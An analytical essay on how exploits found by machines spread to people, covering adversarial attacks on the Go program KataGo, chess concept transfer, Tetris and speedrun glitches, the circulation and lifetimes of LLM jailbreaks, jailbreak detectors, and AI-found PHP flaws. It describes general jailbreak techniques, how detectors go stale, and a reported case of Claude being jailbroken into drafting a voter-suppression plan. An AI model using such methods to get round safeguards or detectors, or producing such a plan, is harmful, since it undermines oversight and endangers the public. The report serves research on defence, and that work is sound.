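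The larger rings made the attack easier again. Pelrine beat the same December 2023 network on the third attempt, this time at 4,096 visits. The attack on the transformer program was the easiest, even at 65,536 visits. The gift attack worked for Pelrine only when KataGo examined a single position per move, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. The researchers suspect this attack is difficult because KataGo has to rate the gift highly without searching far enough ahead to detect the consequences, and a program can arrange that balance more precisely than a person can.

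Pelrine's win after more than 20 attempts also shows how a person who understands an exploit can adapt it. In the failed games, KataGo kept detecting the danger in time. Pelrine then made the last threat to the ring with a move that also threatened a valuable capture elsewhere, so that it looked ordinary. The attacking program does not seem to use this trick.

All of these wins came from one strong amateur who worked with the researchers. They show that a person could still carry out the attack despite the defences, but a typical club player might well give up before the twentieth attempt.

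### KataGo in 2026

In the March 2026 interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples of them. Wu called the underlying problem unsolved, since some unusual combination of a large ring and its surroundings can still make the network misjudge the position. An ordinary player using a well-known version of the attack can therefore expect it to fail more often against a current network than it did in 2022, but old networks don't have this protection.

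KataGo has since begun switching to a different type of network, the transformer. On 29 July 2026, the project announced on its training site the first official release to support transformers, which it described as stronger and more efficient than all the earlier models. On 25 August, it added the first transformers to its main training run and began using them in its self-play games.

The 2024 experiment gives little reason to expect that this switch alone will remove the weakness. But the new networks are much stronger than the transformer in that experiment, and the project they were added to has trained on ring positions for years. Tseng and colleagues tested nothing later than the May 2024 network, so their results cannot show what resources a new attacker would need to beat the networks of 2026, or whether a person could learn its method.

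People can also beat KataGo without using the cyclic attack. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against it by two games to one in July 2026 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). He had a handicap in those games.

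## Which machine discoveries can people learn, and which can they only copy?

Kellin Pelrine learned the cyclic attack from a program's game records but could not make the gift attack work against a KataGo that searched ahead, although a program had won games with both attacks. So whether people can learn to use a machine's discovery depends partly on the discovery itself. Other games help explain the difference, because their players keep detailed public records and a trick that spreads does no harm.

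### A strategy that passed from programs to people

The best-controlled evidence comes from an artificial puzzle. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) paid 1,155 people to move through networks of linked positions. Players made ten moves in each network, winning or losing points on each move. To reach the most valuable links, worth 400 points each, they first had to lose 50 points at least three times. The best strategy earned up to 2,650 points, compared with at most 2,000 for always taking the best immediate reward.

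The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three players in the first generation were programs that had trained for about five minutes. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves, repeated them, tried the same network alone and then saw how their attempt compared. They knew that some players might be programs, but not which ones.

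Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups found the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 groups that included programs, at least one person in the next generation learned it. In nine of them, people were still using it in the last generation, although by then three generations had learned only from other people. Every network was new to the player, so nobody could succeed by memorising a route.

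The researchers had chosen a strategy of suitable difficulty. In their pilot tests, people found simpler strategies without help and could not learn ones that needed long, exact sequences of moves. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn and pass on a machine's discovery, but not how many machine discoveries people could learn.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Brinkmann and colleagues knew the winning strategy in advance. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for chess ideas that nobody had named in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person.

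The researchers defined a concept as a pattern in the numbers inside AlphaZero's network. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines it had examined, and calculated which pattern distinguished the chosen line. This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that applied to only one position.

They then tested whether each concept was teachable, using as the pupil an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same move as the finished version in positions showing the concept. The pupil trained on some of those positions, and the researchers tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter kept only concepts that matched patterns in AlphaZero's games better than patterns in human games, removing 27.1% of the rest.

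Pupils trained on examples of a concept improved much more than pupils trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A short course could also replace 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training, so for programs too, learning a known idea took far less work than discovering it.

The human pupils were four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles. Each first solved puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

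| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson, or who studied unrelated AlphaZero moves in between. Some of the gain may have come from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that players at this level already look for unusual ideas. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance. Only four people took part, each studying different concepts, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

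If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them from examples, without a rule. In one position, most players would continue attacking the black king, but AlphaZero moved its queen back and regrouped its pieces on the other side of the board. The researchers could describe the idea only roughly, as manoeuvres that span the board, and they warned that any such label oversimplifies it.

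*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives a possible reason why such ideas are hard to put into words. The researchers detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, in the early layers of another grandmaster-strength chess program's network with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strong play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%.

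The grandmasters rank in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. Schut and colleagues suspected that only experts could absorb this knowledge, so they chose grandmasters, and they think other students may need to be taught differently. A club player who studied the same puzzles might learn only a few surprising moves.

### How a 13-year-old crashed Tetris

The 1989 Nintendo version of Tetris has no final level, so blocks keep falling until the player runs out of room. For years level 29 was the practical limit, because the blocks then fell too fast for the usual way of pressing the controller. Players developed faster finger techniques, and by 2022 one had reached level 95. The only way left to "beat" the game was to play until it crashed.

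People knew from the code that Nintendo Tetris could crash at very high levels. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris*, which the programmer Mike Birken published in 2014, described how the scoring routine could cause this. In 2021 the developer Greg Cannon built StackRabbit, a program that plays Tetris. It reached level 237 before the game crashed, according to Tom's Hardware.

Hamilton (2024), in *After almost 40 years, someone finally beat ‘Tetris’*, reports that StackRabbit's runs showed how specific events, such as clearing a certain number of lines at once, could trigger a crash. But StackRabbit played a modified version of the game, so players could not simply apply its results to the original. The modification changed how the game kept score, which, according to biggieblog's *Celebrating the first NES Tetris game crash*, gave players some wrong ideas about the crash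 for a long time. Players eventually worked out the crash conditions for the original game themselves and collected them in a large spreadsheet.

Slow arithmetic causes the crash. The game adds the points for a cleared line in many small steps, and higher levels take more steps. From level 155, this can take so long that another part of the software starts before the addition is finished, which crashes the game. The earliest and surest way to trigger the crash is to clear exactly one line on the move that takes the game into level 155.

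On 21 December 2023, 13-year-old Willis Gibson reached that point after about 45 minutes of play. He cleared three lines instead of one, and the game continued. Most of the later triggers work only some of the time, so he had to keep playing without knowing when the next chance would come. Two levels later, on a dark colour scheme that few players practise, he cleared a single line and the game froze. biggieblog's *Looking Beyond the NES Tetris Game Crash* records that two more players crashed the game about two weeks afterwards, both on level 155.

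Anyone can learn the trigger in a minute, but hardly anyone plays well enough to use it. Gibson had finished third in that year's world championship, and only six people had ever reached level 138. StackRabbit contributed less than the Go program did, because it showed players where to look but did not give them a finished method.

### Tricks found frame by frame

Speedrunners try to finish a game as quickly as possible. Some make tool-assisted runs, in which they program every button press in advance and software plays the sequence back. A player known as HappyLee made one for *Super Mario Bros.* in 2011, and Motherboard reports that it was still about two seconds faster than a later record set by hand. The tool does not search for tricks on its own, so tricks found this way are not strictly machine discoveries. They still raise the question of whether people can perform them, because the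 person who finds them does not have to do so in real time.

In 2018 HappyLee used such a tool to demonstrate a trick in the game's world 4-2. Mario slips through a row of blocks and then makes an extremely precise jump onto a pipe, which saves a few frames of about a sixtieth of a second each. Kotaku reports that runners had assumed no person could perform a full, perfect run of the level this way. GoNintendo's *Super Mario Bros. speedrunner pulls of glitch thought to be impossible* reports that a runner named Tole later performed the trick by hand.

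Another *Super Mario Bros.* trick, performed at the flagpole that ends a level, can also take a lot of practice. One player who knew exactly how to do it had managed it only with the game slowed down, and estimated that becoming fairly consistent takes tens of hours. But runners can use the trick in the first level, so they lose little progress if they fail and, as Kotaku Australia points out, can simply start again.

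In March 2025, GamesRadar described a trick in *Super Mario Bros. 2* that began when a player crashed the game by accident. Within days, other runners reproduced the crash and used tools to turn it into a jump straight to the end of the game. The trick needs such exact timing that a person probably could not perform it live. But runners expected to find a way, and the 4-2 trick is a good reason not to rule that out.

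### Five conditions

These cases suggest that people learn a machine's discovery more easily when it reduces to a short rule, tolerates small errors, gives the learner quick feedback, does not need superhuman precision or calculation, and works on more than one version of the target. Some of these five conditions matter more than others.

A short rule lets more people learn a discovery. "Accept early losses" was enough for the network puzzle, and a Go player reduced the cyclic attack to a few diagrams. The grandmasters apparently managed without a rule, but they could compare each example with years of chess experience. Most other learners can probably only copy a discovery that no one can explain.

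The more error an exploit tolerates, the less precisely people must carry it out once they understand the idea. KataGo missed many chances to save its ring, so a human attacker could play some inaccurate moves and still win. Gibson missed the surest trigger but got another chance. The gift attack seems to leave much less room for error.

Quick feedback speeds up practice, but people can do without it if they care enough. Reaching the crash in Tetris took about 45 minutes of play, and three people still managed it within about two weeks. They had already spent years becoming good at the game, and their persistence is weak evidence about casual learners, who may give up much sooner.

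Of the five barriers, only the limits of human precision and calculation are absolute. If every version of a method demands faster hands or deeper calculation than anyone has, a good explanation won't help. But those limits are hard to locate. Players misjudged them at Tetris level 29 and again in world 4-2, so defenders should be cautious about dismissing an exploit because only a machine has performed it so far.

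Whether a discovery works on several versions affects its value more than how easily people can learn it. People can learn a trick that works in only one level of one game, but they have to start again when the game changes. The cyclic attack was more valuable because Pelrine could use the same idea against Leela Zero. StackRabbit's results did not carry over in this way, and players had to redo the analysis before using them.

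The five conditions don't cover whether people want to learn an exploit. In the experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, 90% of the people who could learn from a program chose to, because they could see its high scores. In the researchers' computer simulation, adding programs helped a hard-to-find strategy survive only when learners copied the best performer, not when they copied someone at random. An exploit with a public record of wins is therefore likely to attract more learners than an equally good one whose results are unclear.

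A discovery that fails all five conditions can still spread by being copied. Software can replay a tool-assisted run perfectly for someone with no playing skill. Antithesis, a software-testing company that runs automated searches on Tetris, can recreate any moment of a run exactly by replaying the random choices that led to it. This kind of copying works only when the same game runs under the same conditions.

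### Prompts that people can and cannot read

Automated searches for jailbreaks also produce both kinds of discovery. Some of the prompts are strings of characters and word fragments that make no sense to a reader. A user can paste in such a string but cannot tell which parts matter or how to repair it. Some strings work on several models, so people can use a copied prompt widely without learning anything from it.

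Other searches produce prompts in ordinary language. A reader may recognise the idea behind one and express it in different words, much as a Go player can build the same ring in another part of the board. Chatbots make this easier to learn than Go does, because they answer within seconds and the user doesn't have to react quickly or calculate many moves ahead. But a user who can read a prompt may not understand why it works, and may pick out the wrong feature. Even so, blocking a prompt's exact wording is likely to be less effective when the prompt is readable, because some people will be able to rephrase it.

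## How fast do jailbreaks spread to ordinary users?

Copying a jailbreak prompt takes no practice, so how fast jailbreaks spread depends mostly on how soon people come across them and how long they keep working. Most measurements date from 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, and both the models and the places where people share prompts have changed since then.

These measurements do not show whether anyone gained a harmful ability from a jailbreak. A count of posts may include prompts that stopped working months ago, even if thousands of people can still see them. Testing identifies the prompts that still get the model to answer, but the answers may be wrong or no better than what a search engine would have found.

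### Mostly the work of people

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The researchers counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mainly because users of those platforms had labelled them that way.

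None of the 1,405 prompts is known to come from an automated search. The researchers treated automatic jailbreak generation as a separate topic, but they did not establish who or what wrote each prompt, and some people may have had help from a chatbot. Their results therefore show how jailbreaks spread after someone posts them, but not how often machine-discovered jailbreaks reach the public.

The number of jailbreaks also depends on the definition. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) rechecked the prompts marked as jailbreaks in this study's dataset. After removing duplicates they had 2,674, more than the 1,405 the study reports. They kept only about 900 of these because they wanted general-purpose jailbreaks, which a user can combine with any harmful request. Many of the prompts they rejected were long role-playing stories that could draw out explicit content but had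 no other use.

### From Reddit and Discord to websites

Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks by wording into 131 groups, which usually kept variants of one prompt together, and looked at where each group first appeared. Jailbreaks usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. The earliest and most widely spread group began on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants appeared on other forums and Discord servers about a month later.

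Another group of prompts, which started on Discord, took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The delay was apparently deliberate, because the people sharing them had asked others not to post them on public platforms, where they might be detected. The last prompt the researchers collected from this group dates from about 17 days after the group reached Reddit. Publicity may have led to the prompts being blocked, as the people sharing them feared, but one group is too little evidence to establish this.

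The 23-day average measures how long a prompt took to reach another kind of platform, not how long it took to reach ordinary users. Some ordinary users were already on Reddit, where the forum r/ChatGPT had 2.3 million member accounts, and a jailbreak that appeared there was public from the first day. Other prompts may have circulated for weeks in places the researchers did not search.

Jailbreaks had usually spread from Reddit and Discord to websites, but this was changing during 2023. Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of the jailbreaks in the collection each month until August, after which websites supplied more than 75%. Some people had begun to package a jailbreak with a chatbot and offer the two as a service, so visitors didn't need to copy the prompt. Two of the newest large groups of jailbreaks appeared on only one website, so they hadn't spread there from Reddit or Discord.

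Most jailbreaks did not spread far. About 91% of the groups contained fewer than nine prompts, and on average two accounts shared each of these groups on two sources over 42 days. The 11 larger groups averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Part of this difference comes from size alone, since a group with more prompts has more chances to appear elsewhere.

When Shen and colleagues tested the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, jailbreaks from the 11 large groups succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 64% for a sample from the smaller groups. This small difference only weakly supports their suggestion that people share a jailbreak more widely once it has proved effective. A provider that watches only the most popular prompts will miss many that work almost as well.

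### Few writers, many readers

The 1,405 jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared only one jailbreak. Shen and colleagues concluded that most of the users were amateurs. But 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most active one shared 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted its prompts to newer models.

Far more people read these forums than contributed to them. In 2023 the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, and 183 accounts (about 1.4% of the membership) had posted a jailbreak there. By December 2025 the forum had more than 229,000 users, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Members were probably interested in jailbreaks, but some may never have tried one.

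Records of real conversations give a rough idea of how often people used jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues took about 19,700 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with a public chatbot, and found 54 jailbreaks, or about 0.3%. The true share was probably higher, because they checked by hand only the 1,200 prompts that drew a harmful reply from a screening model.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) gives a much higher figure, classing about 5% of 2.2 million conversations as successful or failed jailbreaks. But it counted every conversation in which the user's messages were toxic, and called the jailbreak successful if the chatbot's replies were toxic too. This definition can include an angry user who swears at a chatbot, and it leaves out someone who politely tricks it into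 giving dangerous instructions. The 0.3% figure is too low, but it is the better guide to how often people used jailbreaks.

### A prompt can stay online after it stops working

To find out which prompts worked, Shen and colleagues wrote 390 questions with the help of GPT-4, covering 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They asked each question five times with each of 55 jailbreaks from the large groups. They counted an attempt as a success only if the model answered the question. They ran the test on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT.

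| Version of GPT-3.5 | Answered without a jailbreak | Average with a jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The jailbreaks worked about as well in June as in March, but most of them failed in November. The model still answered just as many of the questions without a jailbreak, so it had not become stricter in general. It also refused harmless questions, such as simple sums, if one of the failed jailbreaks came first. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised such prompts.

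Shen and colleagues also report that one highly effective jailbreak had been online for more than 240 days, though it may not have worked for all that time. They measured its high success rate on the March version, and jailbreaks that did well on that version often failed on the November one. Because they compared only three versions, the results show only that shared jailbreaks as a group kept working at least from March to June and that most had stopped working by November.

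Creo and colleagues found that chatbot replies in WildChat became less toxic in June 2023, which they attribute to a model update. But when Shen and colleagues tested the March and June versions, the June one was still almost as easy to jailbreak. An update can apparently make everyday conversations less toxic without stopping people who paste in a jailbreak.

Three jailbreaks from the smaller groups still succeeded more than 80% of the time against the November safeguard. The researchers also used software to make small changes to the wording of the blocked prompts, which raised the best success rate from 48% to as much as 86%. Users who could only paste in prompts would have needed just one other person to post an altered copy.

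No later study has measured how long public jailbreaks last in the same way. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system designed to retest each jailbreak prompt after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, but the published results cover only one round of tests. The 2023 lifetimes are therefore the best available, although they describe models that are now outdated.

### What changing attacks do to detectors

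A provider can also screen prompts with a detector, a separate program that blocks suspected jailbreaks before they reach the chatbot. Retraining a detector is much cheaper than retraining the chatbot. But a detector is trained on past attacks, so Piet and colleagues tested how quickly it goes out of date.

Providers do not publish which jailbreaks people use at different times, so the researchers relied on JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted for jailbreaks that worked and against those that did not. They used 188 archived copies of the site to reconstruct the votes for 76 jailbreaks between February and December 2023.

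The researchers then simulated two kinds of user. The simulated novices mostly picked jailbreaks with many votes, because a beginner is likely to find the popular ones first. The simulated experienced users favoured jailbreaks gaining votes fastest. For each day, the researchers drew five jailbreaks for each kind of user, which gave 3,000 examples in total. They added the 900 they had kept from the earlier collection, along with ordinary prompts from WildChat.

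A detector trained on the first month of this data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. That is a large increase for a provider with millions of users, but the detector still caught more than 94% of the attacks, so most later jailbreaks must have resembled earlier ones.

Because the change was slow, the detector needed little human help to keep up. Each week, the researchers retrained it on its own labels for the new prompts. Over the whole period, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks while wrongly blocking one harmless prompt in a thousand. Without retraining, it missed about 4% at the same rate of false alarms. Having people label every prompt did no better.

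A provider that retrained its detector weekly could have updated it about three times in the 23 days that a jailbreak typically took to get from Reddit or Discord to a website. The updates would have helped only if someone had already tried the jailbreak on that provider's chatbot and the detector had recognised it.

The simulation is a weak guide to how fast real users changed their habits. Piet and colleagues treated the day a jailbreak had the most votes as the day it appeared, although people may have been using it for weeks by then. Shen and colleagues report that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If so, votes on old prompts caused much of the later change in that part of the data, and new attacks may have been underrepresented. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector.

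### Where jailbreaks turned up in 2025

Gasmi and colleagues searched Discord, Reddit, the code-sharing site GitHub, X and security forums from January to May 2025. They removed duplicates and tested the remaining 198 prompts on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Where they found the prompts | Number of prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 (42.9%) | 2.8% |
| Reddit | 62 (31.3%) | 2.1% |
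| GitHub | 36 (18.2%) | 1.3% |
| Security forums | 15 (7.6%) | 1.7% |

Discord supplied the most prompts and the most effective ones. Gasmi and colleagues attribute this to users there testing and refining ideas together in real time, but each platform's share of the prompts also depends on which servers and forums the researchers chose. They took a single snapshot, so they could not follow a prompt from one platform to another. Their diagram of a jailbreak moving between platforms shows a hypothetical case.

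The success rates are much lower than the 69% from March 2023, but the two tests measured different things. Shen and colleagues used jailbreaks as people had posted them, while Gasmi and colleagues altered each prompt in 71 ways, such as translating or encoding it, and averaged the results. Many of the alterations may have ruined a prompt that worked in its original form.

An attack with a low average success rate can still be useful. Each prompt was tested 639 times (71 versions on nine models), so a 2% success rate means about 13 successes, and a persistent user needs only one. Gasmi and colleagues also report success rates of 11% for prompts they rated low-risk and 17% for those they rated moderate-risk. The number of tests behind these higher figures suggests that the researchers counted a version as successful if it worked on at least one of the nine models, although the paper does not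 explain this. If so, the higher figures are closer to what someone with access to several chatbots would experience.

Users may have to do more of that searching than they did in 2023. Back then, the best jailbreaks written for ChatGPT also succeeded more than 90% of the time on four models from other developers. In 2025, only 17% of the alterations succeeded more than 2% of the time on models from both companies. Success rates ranged from 0.6% of tests on the most resistant model to 4.1% on the least resistant, so how well a shared prompt works now depends heavily on which chatbot the user has.

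### Can beginners do it?

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, asked 92 people who had used ChatGPT before to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. The researchers classed the half who had rated their knowledge of jailbreaks at five or less out of ten as novices, and the rest as experts. Everyone could try as often as they liked.

Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking for the story directly, and the model always refused. Almost half of the novices then made small changes to the request, which did not work either. Some never succeeded, but many others invented approaches that worked, including one that appeared in none of the 448 jailbreaks the researchers had collected online. Everyone who tried that approach got at least one detailed story.

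The experts did better and were more likely to succeed in several ways. Most of them imitated jailbreaks that were already public, often borrowing words and names from them. This is the study's strongest evidence that people can adapt a shared jailbreak, but it is only suggestive, because the experts may also have been better at writing prompts in other ways. Letting half of the participants use ChatGPT to help write their prompts made no statistically significant difference.

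Yu and colleagues deliberately gave participants no examples, so they tested whether people could invent a jailbreak, which should be harder than reusing one. To test reuse, researchers would have to give novices some prompts from a forum to try on a current model and see what they did when the first one failed. The study's results also cannot show how a typical user would fare against a model from 2026, because it used a 2023 model and a fairly mild request, and most of the participants were under 26.

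### An answer is not yet a gain

Even careful studies of jailbreaks assess only the model's reply. Shen and colleagues required an answer to the question, but a specific answer can still be wrong or easy to find elsewhere. Many of their questions were also about subjects ChatGPT would often help with anyway. It answered 97% of the questions about political lobbying without a jailbreak and 90% with one, because some jailbreaks gave it a role so narrow that it refused to do anything else. But for questions about illegal activity, jailbreaks raised the share answered from 5% to 52%.

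Some jailbreaks also made the answers worse. One group of prompts required the model to swear in every sentence. When the researchers used one of them to ask about joint pain, they got abuse instead of sensible advice.

*Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which the news site Transformer jailbroke Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and got it to write an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting in the midterms. The plan included fake social media accounts, sample posts and staffing needs. An ordinary user could not have carried it out, because the operation would have cost millions of dollars. The journalists showed that the safeguards could fail, but they did not show that anyone had used such a plan.

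They also needed a long conversation, whereas most research on spread covers prompts that a user pastes in once. Piet and colleagues left out attacks that take several messages. Someone repeating a long conversation has to respond to the model's replies, which is closer to learning a method than to copying a text. Such attacks may therefore spread more slowly than single prompts, but nobody has measured this.

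To measure uplift, researchers would have to give people the same harmful task with and without a jailbroken model and compare how well they did. None of these studies did that, so they cannot show how many users became more dangerous.

### Closing the forums

Platforms have started to act against people who share jailbreaks as well as against the prompts. In December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak. PiunikaWeb reports that X was changing its rules at the same time to make jailbreaking punishable.

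A ban makes jailbreaks harder to come across for casual users, who are the most likely to depend on a popular public forum. It may do little to stop the few people who write and refine them. In 2023 such people already worked on several platforms at once, and the Discord group that asked for secrecy kept its prompts off Reddit for almost five months. If the ban drives more of them into private groups, new jailbreaks may reach ordinary users later, but providers may also learn about them later.

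### When the jailbreak comes from a machine

Piet and colleagues left machine-made jailbreaks out of their collection because they considered them rarer, more expensive and too difficult for most attackers. That was a reasonable description of finding such a jailbreak in 2023, but it doesn't apply to copying one that someone has posted.

An automated system can also do the work that novices find hard. Yu and colleagues took 766 prompts that had failed in their user study and had one AI model rewrite them repeatedly while another judged the results. Of the 766 prompts, 729 produced the fake news story within 100 attempts.

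Machine-made jailbreaks may also be harder for detectors to catch. The weekly retraining worked because new jailbreaks resembled old ones, but some automated searches produce strings that look nothing like what people write. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second detector, which checks whether a suspicious prompt also gets a model to comply with other harmful requests. It was less accurate on familiar jailbreaks but better at catching machine-made ones not in the training data.

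Creo and colleagues worry about the same possibility. By their measures, the language in toxic conversations was hardly more complex than in ordinary ones, and it did not become more complex over time. They conclude that people on their own reach a limit in how complex their jailbreaks become, and they warn that researchers could change this by publishing stronger attacks for others to copy. Their broad definition of a jailbreak makes the limit doubtful, but the warning does not depend on it, because people can copy prompts they could never have written.

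## How soon are machine-found software flaws used in attacks?

Public records of software flaws are better than those of jailbreaks. A confirmed flaw usually gets a CVE, which is an entry in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Security companies also record when they first see evidence of an attack that uses the flaw. In 2026, researchers began tracking which flaws AI had helped find.

So far, attackers are known to have used only about one in 76 of those AI-found flaws. But they attacked one within four days of its publication, and in October someone tried to attack the web language PHP before its developers had released a fix.

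### From discovery to the last update

Usually, someone finds a flaw and reports it to the software's maker. The maker then writes a fix and releases it, normally with a public notice and a CVE. Some users install the fix within hours, and others never do. Attacks can start at any point after the discovery. A flaw that attackers use before a fix is available is called a zero-day.

When a maker releases a fix, anyone with the old and new versions of the program can compare them and see what changed. An attacker still has to work out how to use the flaw, but no longer has to search the whole program for it. The release therefore spares attackers part of the cost of finding an exploit (*F* in the first section). Makers cannot prevent this by keeping their public notice vague, because users need the changed program itself.

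Releasing a fix protects the people who install it but makes everyone else easier to attack. AI has also made the rest of the attacker's work cheaper, as the Linux exploit written by Anthropic's model showed.

### PHP, August to November 2026

PHP runs on more than 70% of websites by some estimates. In October 2026 its developers fixed two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The dates come mainly from the PHP Foundation's account, reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), and from Amazon's account, quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026).

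| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | PHP has an outside security audit; the history of one flaw goes back to this point, but the developers take no action |
| 11 August 2026 | A researcher at the security firm Calif reports both flaws |
| 17 October | One of Amazon's decoy servers receives the first known attack attempt |
| 19 October | Rumours about the flaws appear on social media |
| 20 October | The developers announce that a fix will come the next day |
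| 21 October, about 02:00 UTC | Exploit code and further attack attempts start to appear |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | Scheduled release of the fix |
| 25 October | The security firm Dream finds traces of a campaign that took control of 25 servers |

The developers had hesitated in 2024 because every possible fix had drawbacks and nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code. In 2026, reviewers examined PHP with AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the resulting reports showed how serious the problem was. Similarly, people had noticed the weakness involving rings in Go years before a machine search turned it into a way to win.

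Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI says AI found the flaws before attackers did. The known dates fit that claim. The first recorded attack attempt came 67 days after Calif's report, but four days before users could get the fix. PHP's developers needed all of that head start to prepare a fix that wouldn't break other software.

CJ Moses, who described the 17 October attempt in a post on Amazon's security blog, does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws. Several companies had received the fix in advance, so someone may have leaked the flaws. The attacker may also have found them independently. OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits had all found the same flaws as Calif, so another group with similar tools could have too.

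More information became public in the last two days. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) describes a public notice that gave the release time but not the nature of the flaws. Calif then posted a video of its exploit by mistake, and copies kept circulating after the firm deleted it. According to the PHP Foundation, the software company Chainguard broke the embargo, the agreement to keep the flaws private, by publishing packages with the fix early on 21 October. Attackers could study those packages while most users were still waiting for the fix. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

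Attempted attacks began before the release, but Amazon could not tell whether any of those it saw would have worked on a real system. The PHP Foundation found no working exploit among those that circulated on 20 October. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass activity began shortly after the release. Tsai quotes later reports that an attack on a decoy server succeeded and that Dream found the campaign had reached systems in an environment affiliated with the US government. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, counts 24 firewalls in what appears to be the same campaign.

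These break-ins are serious, but few for a language that runs most of the web. In late October, Wiz had still seen only a limited number of attempts and knew of no public exploit that worked against any target. Tsai passes on one explanation, that the attack works much less reliably on busy servers than on quiet test machines. Attackers had the knowledge early, but most may have lacked an exploit good enough to use widely.

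Many servers will remain exposed for a long time. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them with versions that no longer receive updates. Not all of those addresses are confirmed to be vulnerable. The security firm Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch. Even people who had updated promptly needed to update again in November. The developers fixed seven more critical flaws that month, and one of these fixes completed the October repair, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

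### Fourteen out of 1,061

The PHP case attracted attention because it was exceptional. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) combined two lists of flaws that AI had helped to find, one from a research initiative at Berkeley and one, kept by VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity, of flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck knew of attacks on 14 of the 1,061 flaws in the combined list, or 1.3%.

The company puts the rate for all software flaws at 1.4% in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) finds no sign in the data that attackers are more likely to use a flaw because AI found it.

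That conclusion is reasonable, but the matching percentages make it look more secure than it is. With only fourteen cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. VulnCheck also calculated the two rates differently. The 1.4% is the number of flaws newly known to be under attack, including some published years ago, divided by the number of flaws published in those six months. The 1.3% covers one particular group of flaws, many of them probably recent.

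A fairer comparison would use flaws of the same age. VulnCheck's figures imply that about 35,000 flaws were new in the first half of 2026 and that attackers used roughly 200, or about 0.6%, within 31 days of publication. AI-found flaws might therefore attract attackers somewhat more often than other flaws of the same age. To check this, researchers would need the publication date of each of the 1,061 AI-found flaws.

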